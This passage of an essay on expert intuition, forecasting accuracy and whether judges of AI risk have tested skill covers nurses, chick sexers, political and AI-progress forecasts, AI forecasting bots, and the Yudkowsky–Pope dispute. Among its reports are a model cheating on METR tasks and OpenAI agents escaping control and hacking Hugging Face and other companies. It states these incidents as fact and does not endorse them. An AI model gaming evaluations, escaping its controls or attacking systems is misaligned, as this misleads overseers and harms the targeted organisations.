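A clerk could almost apply these rules, but one of the signs of infection was the "look of the baby", which the interviews had not broken down further.

The interview method is good at finding candidate cues but poor at showing how accurate the experts are. Nurses choose which cases to describe, and they already know how each case ended. Militello's highly experienced nurses were classed as experts because their managers had nominated them, and their strategies hardly differed from those of nurses with one to three years in intensive care. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill, but the interviews did not measure accuracy, so they cannot show whether the senior nurses were better.

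Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reviews the evidence for the method. In one study, people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after the first interview, so their accounts were stable, though they could still have been wrong. In another, nurses who had not taken part judged the findings accurate and useful. In one simpler version of the method, the expert works through an invented case and the interviewer asks about each judgment, so less depends on the expert's memory. After a six-hour workshop, 23 graduate students used this and other simpler versions to interview firefighters and naval technicians, and obtained information that specialists considered relevant and accurate.

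Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the infection cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training program, which spread widely. There is less evidence that such training works. A children's hospital in Cincinnati used interviews with 14 doctors to build simulations of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to reproduce an important cue. When 18 doctors tried the simulations before the training began, they recognized sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. Experts' odds of recognizing it were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the study could not show that experts were better.

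Instructors later said that trainees had improved, and the hospital missed a series of cases in units those trainees did not cover. Militello treats this as a natural experiment. The result is encouraging, but the units may have differed in other ways.

### The chick sexers

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as possible, since males lay no eggs and eat expensive feed. The comb and other obvious signs of sex don't appear until about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, Japanese specialists discovered how to tell the sexes apart by a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professionals learned to sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each bead for about half a second.

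The skill soon acquired a mystique. A historical article in Canadian Poultry Magazine describes letters asking whether only a few Japanese people with an "extra sense" could learn it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a sexer recalls a colleague saying of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

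In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what chick sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of pictures. They compared the circled areas and saw that the bead bulged outward in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers could already put part of this into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the knowledge was not entirely tacit.

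Biederman and Shiffrar then showed 18 pictures to students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Some of them spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. Those who tried again without the instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged 72 percent on the same pictures. After reading the page, the novices also tended to get the same pictures right and wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from .21 to .82.

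The novices would not have beaten the professionals in a hatchery. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle a live chick, whose bead they can press to see its shape more clearly. They also need to hold the bird properly and recognize unusual types, which takes years to learn. Still, a good part of what looked like an extra sense was a simple cue that nobody had pointed out to the novices, so being unable to explain a skill does not mean that it is too complex to explain.

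### Unexplained and untested

Hatcheries could rely on chick sexers who couldn't explain their decisions, because someone could check the results. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a sexer 1 cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer with 97 percent accuracy therefore lost 8 cents on every hundred chicks, while one with 99.4 percent accuracy earned about 78 cents. Blood tests also provided a check on the nurses' hunches, though a less systematic one.

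An explanation could not have replaced these checks. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens. An explanation is still useful because it lets experts teach what they know and lets other people test the cues separately.

Being unable to explain a judgment is weak evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein say that skilled people are often unaware of the cues they use, and that unskilled people are even less likely to know where their judgments come from. Suppose 70 percent of skilled judges and 90 percent of unskilled ones can't explain how they decide. If a judge has a 50 percent chance of being skilled, learning that they can't explain their judgments lowers that chance only to about 44 percent.

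A test can provide far stronger evidence. Suppose the same person gets 18 out of 20 yes-or-no cases right, where guessing would be right half the time. Someone with a true accuracy of 90 percent is about 1,600 times as likely to get that score as someone who is guessing. An untested judgment may be right, but it lacks this kind of support, and many experts who felt equally sure of their insight did badly when researchers tested them.

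Skill is also less likely to develop when there is no way to test it, because experts need to learn from the same outcomes that an observer would use to check their judgments. If nobody had ever confirmed the sex of the chicks, the sexers could not have shown that they were skilled, and they probably would not have become skilled.

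## Forecasts of politics and of AI progress

Parole boards and admissions committees judge many similar people, so a researcher can collect hundreds of outcomes and build a formula from them. Elections, wars and new technologies provide far fewer similar cases. People still make predictions about them with specific dates, and since the 1980s researchers have scored many of these predictions, first about politics and more recently about AI.

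### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known of these studies for almost 20 years and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. As Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, based on how likely each one seemed. They might have to say whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or whether economic growth would fall below 1.75 percent, exceed 3.25 percent or land in between. Most of the forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and some were outside the expert's own field.

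The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Collins adds in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that more elaborate statistical models, which forecast a quantity from past values of that quantity and related ones, were much more accurate than the experts.

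An extrapolation rule carries forward the latest figure, or the recent direction of change, without using any other information about politics. The experts could use the same figure along with everything else they knew, so they had an even larger advantage in information than most of Meehl's clinicians. Governments and growth rates often stay roughly where they are, so a rule that never predicts a break will usually be right. Its average score therefore hides the fact that it misses every break and gives no help in predicting when the next one will come.

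Accuracy also varied with how the experts reasoned. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's contrast between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting facts. Foxes changed their minds more readily, remembered more of their mistakes and made more accurate forecasts. Hedgehogs can usually state their big idea very clearly, so their lower accuracy has little to do with whether a judgment can be put into words. Knowing a subject well increased experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

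### What selection and averaging added

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five teams competed to forecast world events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of a question about whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions generally resolved within a month to a year, and the organizers picked ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 percent. That excluded many of the questions on which an extrapolation rule scores well because "no change" is nearly certain.

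The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit three practices: training people to think in probabilities, having them work in teams, and putting the top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters together in elite teams. The members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters, a name they had earned with a record of scored predictions. Meehl had asked for the same kind of record from any clinician who claimed to be an exception.

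Tournaments of this kind measure accuracy with the Brier score. Each possible answer contributes the square of the difference between its forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if the answer proved right and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of these squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 either way.

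Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves this score. Suppose one forecaster says 60 percent, another says 90 percent, and the event happens. They score 0.32 and 0.02, or 0.17 on average. Their average forecast, 75 percent, scores 0.125. On a yes-or-no question the gain is always twice the variance of the forecasts, so the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it gains most when the forecasters disagree most.

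### Statistical models against the crowd

IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams combined human forecasts with automatic statistical ones. Researchers also scored the statistical models separately, so the competition provides a comparison like Meehl's for forecasts of world events.

*Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) reports on the first trial, held in 2018. The average Brier score was 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the model and 0.43 for workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The model could answer only 49 of the 156 questions, because the rest had no usable series of past data. On those 49, volunteers without help from charts or models scored 0.28, and both the hired workers and the model scored 0.39. The model predicted the number of killings by the Nigerian group Boko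 Haram better than people did, but it did worse on oil production and food prices. Software bugs and outdated figures had damaged some of its forecasts.

The second trial, in 2019, was larger and the models were better. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes eight months of forecasts on 398 questions. The best model averaged two standard methods for extending a series of past values, and it did better than more complex models such as a neural network. On the 153 questions that allowed a comparison, it beat the average human forecast but finished slightly behind the best weighted average of forecasts from people who had not seen any model's output. That average gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. A few very bad forecasts, some due to faulty data, account for part of the model's shortfall.

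So the usual result held for individuals but not for a carefully combined crowd. The crowd's forecast still depended on a formula, because people supplied the judgments and an algorithm weighted and combined them. Sawyer and Dawes had recommended this division of labor for other reasons.

The crowd and the model also did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, so combining them seemed likely to improve accuracy. The best hybrid forecast scored 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best human-only system in the competition. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists this 10 percent improvement among the program's accomplishments. But about 97 percent of the improvement came from pooling more people's forecasts and weighting them better, and only 3 percent came from including the model's forecasts in the final average. Some of those people had looked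 at model forecasts before answering, which seems to have helped a little, but the effect was too small to be statistically significant.

The subject is part of the reason models do not dominate here. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a paper in Perspectives on Psychological Science, calls world politics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* lists the conditions that favor statistical models: a continuous trend, plenty of clean data, and a quantity that is not affected by predictions about it. AI progress meets these conditions only in part. Benchmark scores often follow smooth trends, but there are few data, and the people who produce the trend also read the forecasts, which could influence their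 work.

### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores to the chance of extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 short-term questions with known answers. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

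| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

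Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, underestimated it more. The four errors are related, since one unexpected improvement in language models would raise all four results. A forecast of 10 percent also allows that the event could happen. But the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate here.

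Superforecasters' tendency to expect less change than experts made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

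Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. As individuals, though, they did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The two rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

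Forecasters with better and worse short-term scores held similar views of the long-term danger, so the scores don't help us decide whose view to trust.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The most closely watched trend in AI comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data show the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If H is the horizon today, the trend gives

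horizon after t months = H × 2^(t/7)

which is a factor of about 3.3 per year.

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. As Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours because of hints that progress had recently sped up. By early March, both figures looked too low.

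This is about as direct a comparison of judgment with a trend line as the field offers. Cotra's judgment beat the trend since 2019, moving the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's revised data showed the horizon growing about tenfold a year since 2024. Extending that trend from five hours would give about 50 hours at the end of 2026, which is more than Cotra forecast. METR had raised the possibility of a speed-up in its original report, but on only six data points, and it published the revision after Cotra made the forecast. Extrapolating requires deciding where the trend line begins, and in this case the decision changes the answer by a factor of about three.

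The outcome is also hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice the central estimate. By June 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Cotra's 24 hours was too high for that model if the lowest number is used, but far too low if either of the others is.

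The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on a stricter measure, the length of software task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Doubling every seven months would give about 3.3 hours, so the experts and superforecasters had in effect extended the older, slower trend. Tenfold growth per year would give about 7 hours.

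For later years, the same people forecast slower progress than even the older trend, which would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median superforecaster expected that milestone in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. The experts seem to have expected progress to continue at its usual pace for a few months and then slow sharply. A much broader milestone was AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. No trend can be reliably extrapolated that far, and nobody can yet score these answers.

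### Other forecasts of AI progress

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific achievements in 2026. In each of five fields, such as mathematics or event planning, Cotra gave an easier task an 80 percent chance of being done by December and a harder one a 20 percent chance. If those probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's own review on 13 August, found that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It had also more or less done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

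Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than the forecasts had implied. In January some people whose views Cotra respected had called the same forecasts somewhat too optimistic about AI. But the tasks were not a fair sample of human work, because Cotra chose them partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Enthusiasts have erred in the other direction by overestimating revenue. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted very rapid progress and sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* found that revenue was no more than about $60 billion, even on the most generous estimate from March 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known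 for predicting fast progress, have also changed their minds more than once, moving their expected dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts two guesses from 2025 about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two. By the following summer, AI systems matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Extrapolating the trend on that benchmark had pointed to 2026 or 2027, so Cowen's guess was about as accurate as that extrapolation, and Silver's was too late by most of a decade. Silver is known for statistical forecasts of elections, but that skill evidently did not carry over to this question.

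Judgment has sometimes matched or slightly beaten a trend line in forecasting AI progress. These successes are single cases, and in each one another well-informed person forecast less accurately than the same trend line. Nobody has shown that any individual can match or beat trend lines repeatedly. Most errors in forecasting technical benchmarks have been underestimates of progress.

### AI systems as forecasters

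An AI forecaster is usually a general language model combined with software that searches for news and turns the model's answers into a probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system at the top of its table in July 2026, built by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability.

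The institute found that Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison was indirect, because the superforecasters had last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering different questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that its own client work had not shown language models to be as good. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the question, and it concedes that its sample is small. It also cited the large margin by which professionals had been beating AI in contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by then that margin had almost disappeared.

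*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores from those contests, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Each score is the bot team's average points per question relative to the professionals, so zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
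| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Selecting the best forecasters mattered for bots, as it had for people. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

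The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, shows the same change. Each Cup has about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 23rd out of about 540 entrants in the autumn of 2025. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that people took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found a bot leading the unfinished summer Cup on 20 August, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Luck can greatly affect rankings based on about 50 questions, so the near tie in Wilson's contest is better evidence of how people and AI systems compare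 than the Cup rankings are.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the benchmark shows entrants the current market price, which is already a kind of average forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants would have done better to follow the simple rule of copying that price, and that none demonstrably improved on it. Goldberg's judges also had trouble improving on his rule when they could see its answer. A few entrants may still have a small real advantage, which would be hard to detect among so many.

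### Accuracy without a rule that anyone can write down

Meehl compared human judgment with formulas that anyone could read. AI forecasters fit neither category. A language model's judgment is tacit in the sense that nobody can write out how it gets from a set of news reports to a probability of 35 percent, because the calculation runs through billions of numbers that no one chose individually. The model can generate reasons if asked, but like the cyclist's theory of balance, those reasons may not describe what produced the answer.

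Forecasting with a language model isn't quite mechanical prediction either, since the model can give different answers to the same question. Builders average out this inconsistency, much as Goldberg did with the scatter in his psychologists' judgments. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, correct the result for past over- or underconfidence, and keep it from getting too close to 0 or 100 percent. The last steps are simple, explicit rules, so the best systems apply a formula to judgments that nobody can explain.

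An AI forecaster's accuracy is as easy to check as a formula's. A builder can freeze a system, ask it hundreds of questions and later compare its forecasts with the outcomes. The questions have to be about future events because the model may have read about past ones in training. This makes the test a form of cross-validation. The results also provide the regular feedback that people need to learn a skill, and builders use them to improve the next version.

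AI forecasters earned credit through a long list of scored predictions on questions that resolved within weeks or months, and their makers did not have to explain them first. These forecasters are a counterexample to the natural conclusion from the early contests that judgment nobody can spell out is inferior.

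## Whether judges of AI risk could have learned the skill they claim

Nobody who judges whether advanced AI will destroy humanity has a track record like the AI forecasters'. Some of these judges still claim an insight they can't pass on, and others feel sure that all will be well but can't quite say why. Even though they lack such a record, we can ask whether they ever had a chance to learn the skill.

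### An ability that its owner cannot explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, makes the clearest claim to tacit insight into the subject. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022, lists 43 reasons why building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) restates the case in a more orderly way and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if AI smarter than people arrives this decade. Much of the argument is therefore explicit, and anyone can check it for mistakes.

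Yudkowsky says he can't explain how he came to see these problems. He writes that he worked them out without anyone prompting him, that this ability is "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" to him, and that he doesn't know how to train it into others. In his view, reading the list can't make someone a core researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch. In earlier debates with other researchers, he had similarly said that they lacked a theoretical grasp that people might acquire only through homework exercises, and that he had not figured out the exercises.

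Whether a judge of AI risk has the claimed skill matters when people agree on the written reasons but disagree about a particular safeguard. Yudkowsky says he can immediately see gaping holes in every existing plan. His verdict on a plan is evidence beyond his stated reasons only if he has the skill he describes.

### Security mindset

Yudkowsky suspects that the ability is related to security mindset, the habit of looking at a system and seeing how it could fail. *Security mindset* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier saw that he could instead paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

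Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) distinguishes security mindset from ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file that holds everyone's passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But a flaw that exposes the file may also expose the key, and hiding seven keys would not help much more. A programmer with security mindset tries not to depend on the file staying secret. The computer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which is very hard to unscramble but can still be used to check what a user types.

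The expert in the dialogue calls security mindset "not entirely effable" and knows of no simple manual for acquiring it. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the same character says that the talent is separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that people who have it can tell who lacks it but others may not be able to. If so, an outsider has no direct way to choose between two people who both claim the talent.

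In computer security, outsiders don't have to rely on experts' claims to skill, because attackers break into real systems and show which designs were weak. The skill also seems at least partly teachable. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* is a graded assignment in which students look at the world as Schneier does and post what they notice. The assignment doesn't show that students improve, but one reader of Yudkowsky's work reports starting with no security mindset and gaining some over the years from his examples.

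Feedback in security is also lopsided, because people remember warnings that came true and forget warnings about attacks that never happened. An expert who lists everything that could go wrong can therefore look, and feel, more perceptive than their full record justifies.

### Deep knowledge

Yudkowsky has also described his insight as a grasp of deep patterns. Adam Shimi, a researcher in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), collected Yudkowsky's remarks on the subject and interprets this as knowledge of causes that rules out many possibilities at once. Shallow knowledge is knowing a trend without knowing what drives it. Computer chips, for example, improved steadily for decades, but that pace depended on human engineers and might change if AI systems took over their work. Someone with deep knowledge understands the causes but can rarely give exact numbers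 or dates. It is mostly useful for identifying what can't work, as when a physicist rejects a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears.

The comparison with physics is weakest on evidence. The laws of thermodynamics have survived an enormous number of tests, and no comparable body of tests supports Yudkowsky's principles. He partly concedes this, saying that if alignment were a matter of thermodynamics, the debate would already be over.

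Yudkowsky's other example is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity largely by thinking about what physical laws are like. The rest of us know that his intuition was good because astronomers' tests of the theory succeeded, though he may well have had good reason to be confident beforehand. We seldom hear about physicists whose elegant ideas failed. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly thought that people easily overestimate how strongly the existing data support a beautiful theory, and that testable predictions are about the only reliable protection.

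### Confidence that all will be well

Tacit judgment is at least as common among people who doubt the danger, though fewer of them describe it as a skill. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer read *AGI Ruin* in 2022 and found it intellectually convincing, though it didn't feel real. "Deep down" the writer remained skeptical that AI would cause extinction or a serious loss of control in the next few years, until a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The writer's skepticism had survived an argument they couldn't answer, which suggests that it rested on something other than reasons they could state.

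Other skeptics cite experience. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered objections to his forecast that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). A reader named Jim, who used AI at work all day, had written that "this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel replied that he also used the systems daily and had long argued that their weak ability to learn limited their usefulness. Both get quick feedback on what current models can do. That should make them good judges of current models, but they learn much less from it about models that nobody has built.

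The same limit applies to longer experience. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview about why Kaplan rejects the predictions of catastrophe and what the year's incidents with rogue agents did and didn't show. A veteran has seen many promises about AI fail and may be good at spotting hype. But in that time nobody had to control a system more capable than its makers, so a veteran has had no practice at judging whether people could.

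### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, has made a much more explicit case against Yudkowsky's view. One of his main objections is that training an AI system is unlike defending a computer. Attackers adapt, so a defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks may soon block almost none, whereas a training algorithm doesn't try to defeat the people who use it. Pope considers a training method close to a full solution if it produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time. He adds that most human activities don't call for security mindset, and that security mindset would be a terrible way to raise a child.

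Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but thinks researchers should concentrate on training methods that don't produce one. A defender of Yudkowsky's view can reply that finding such methods requires security mindset. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents show that a leading company's training and controls failed to prevent adversarial behavior, but not that better methods would fail too.

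Pope also questions Yudkowsky's intuition about which technical problems are hard. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, had not worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had worked on the first try, in less than a day. Yudkowsky had also dismissed the idea that neural networks would become intelligent just because they resembled the brain. Pope argues that someone who misjudges ordinary machine learning is unlikely to be a good judge of how hard alignment is.

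These examples are fair evidence, because the outcomes are known and the problems are related. But Pope chose them to make a case, and we can't tell from a few mistakes how often someone is right. The argument also depends on alignment resembling the rest of machine learning, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

### Who has had useful feedback

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and enough practice with feedback. These conditions apply to both optimists and pessimists about AI risk. People on both sides have had practice, but usually at something other than judging AI risk.

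| Judge | What they practice on | Usual feedback | What the feedback can't teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security expert | Attacking and defending computers | Successful break-ins | Whether AI training fails in similar ways |
| Machine learning researcher | Training and testing models | Test results, often within days | Whether methods still work on systems more capable than people |
| Daily user of AI | Tasks at work | Usually immediate | What future models will do |
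| Critic of plans for controlling superintelligence | Written proposals | Other people's opinions | Whether a plan would actually have failed |

The last row is closest to the skill that Yudkowsky claims, and it applies equally to anyone who finds those plans reassuring. Someone can spend twenty years criticizing proposals and become very good at finding objections that colleagues accept, but only a trial could show which objections mattered. Valid cues may exist, since a flawed plan probably has features that a skilled reader could notice, but so far people have had little opportunity to learn which features to look for.

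In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala applied criteria of this kind to AI predictions, drawing on Shanteau's work on which tasks experts do well or badly. Experts who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost no feedback, face a problem nobody has solved before, and disagree about which evidence matters. Armstrong and Sotala therefore expected these predictions to be poor.

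Armstrong and Sotala then examined 95 predictions of when such AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. Both groups most often put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. These were predictions of dates, and someone could be wrong about when AI will arrive but right about how dangerous it will be. But judges of the danger also lack feedback, which was one of the main reasons to expect the predicted dates to be unreliable.

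### Two replies from Yudkowsky

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates the demand for a track record. He argues that people whose talent is easy to verify usually work in fields where they quickly learn whether a result is good, and that they may do less well without such feedback. He doubts that hiring proven geniuses from other fields would produce great alignment research.

In his other reply, Yudkowsky says that young scientists often start out optimistic, run into unexpected difficulties and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. The organizers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which helped found the field of AI, thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language in one summer. They survived their mistake, and the field learned from it. If the first major failure with advanced AI kills everyone, there will be no veterans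 to give warnings, so he concludes that people should adopt the veteran's pessimism now.

Both replies explain why a skilled judge of AI risk might have no track record, but neither shows that any particular judge is skilled, since an unskilled judge would have no record either. The point about proven talent also weakens Yudkowsky's appeal to security mindset, because people develop that skill in a field where break-ins give them feedback. If proven skill in other fields may not carry over to alignment, skill in security may not either.

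The argument about veterans gives everyone a reason to expect trouble, since hard projects usually bring surprises. But anyone can learn that from the ordinary history of science and engineering, without special insight. Veterans are also sometimes wrong. Many experienced researchers expected very large neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, but those networks became the basis of modern AI.

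Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case for catastrophe can't be tested and that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. Their company, Mechanize, has a stake in the dispute, since its critics say that its work will destroy the world. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. That reply has some force for the written arguments, because people can examine their logic before any outcome is known, but it doesn't help with an intuition that its holder can't explain.

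### Disguised repeats

One partial substitute for a track record is to show judges the same case twice without telling them. A researcher could collect 20 plans for keeping AI under control, rewrite each with different names and wording, and ask judges to rate both versions several weeks apart.

If the two sets of ratings hardly agree, they can't be very accurate. If the judge's errors on the two occasions are unrelated and the two sets have a correlation of r, the validity of either set can't be higher than the square root of r. If r is .36, the validity can't exceed .60, however well the judge understands the subject.

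Consistency alone doesn't show skill, because a judge who gives every plan the same rating is perfectly consistent. Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss therefore proposed dividing how much a judge's ratings differ between cases by how much they differ when the judge rates the same case again. A skilled judge should have a high ratio. A judge who says that every plan will fail, or that every plan will work, could be right about all of them, but this test couldn't show it, because the ratings contain no information about which plan is better.

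Someone who applies a false theory consistently could also have a high ratio, so a good result doesn't prove accuracy. A stronger test would include cases with known answers. For example, judges could study several safeguards on existing AI systems and say which ones a team of testers had broken. Someone who did well would have shown some skill at seeing how safeguards fail, even if they couldn't explain their choices.

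### Agreement between people working apart

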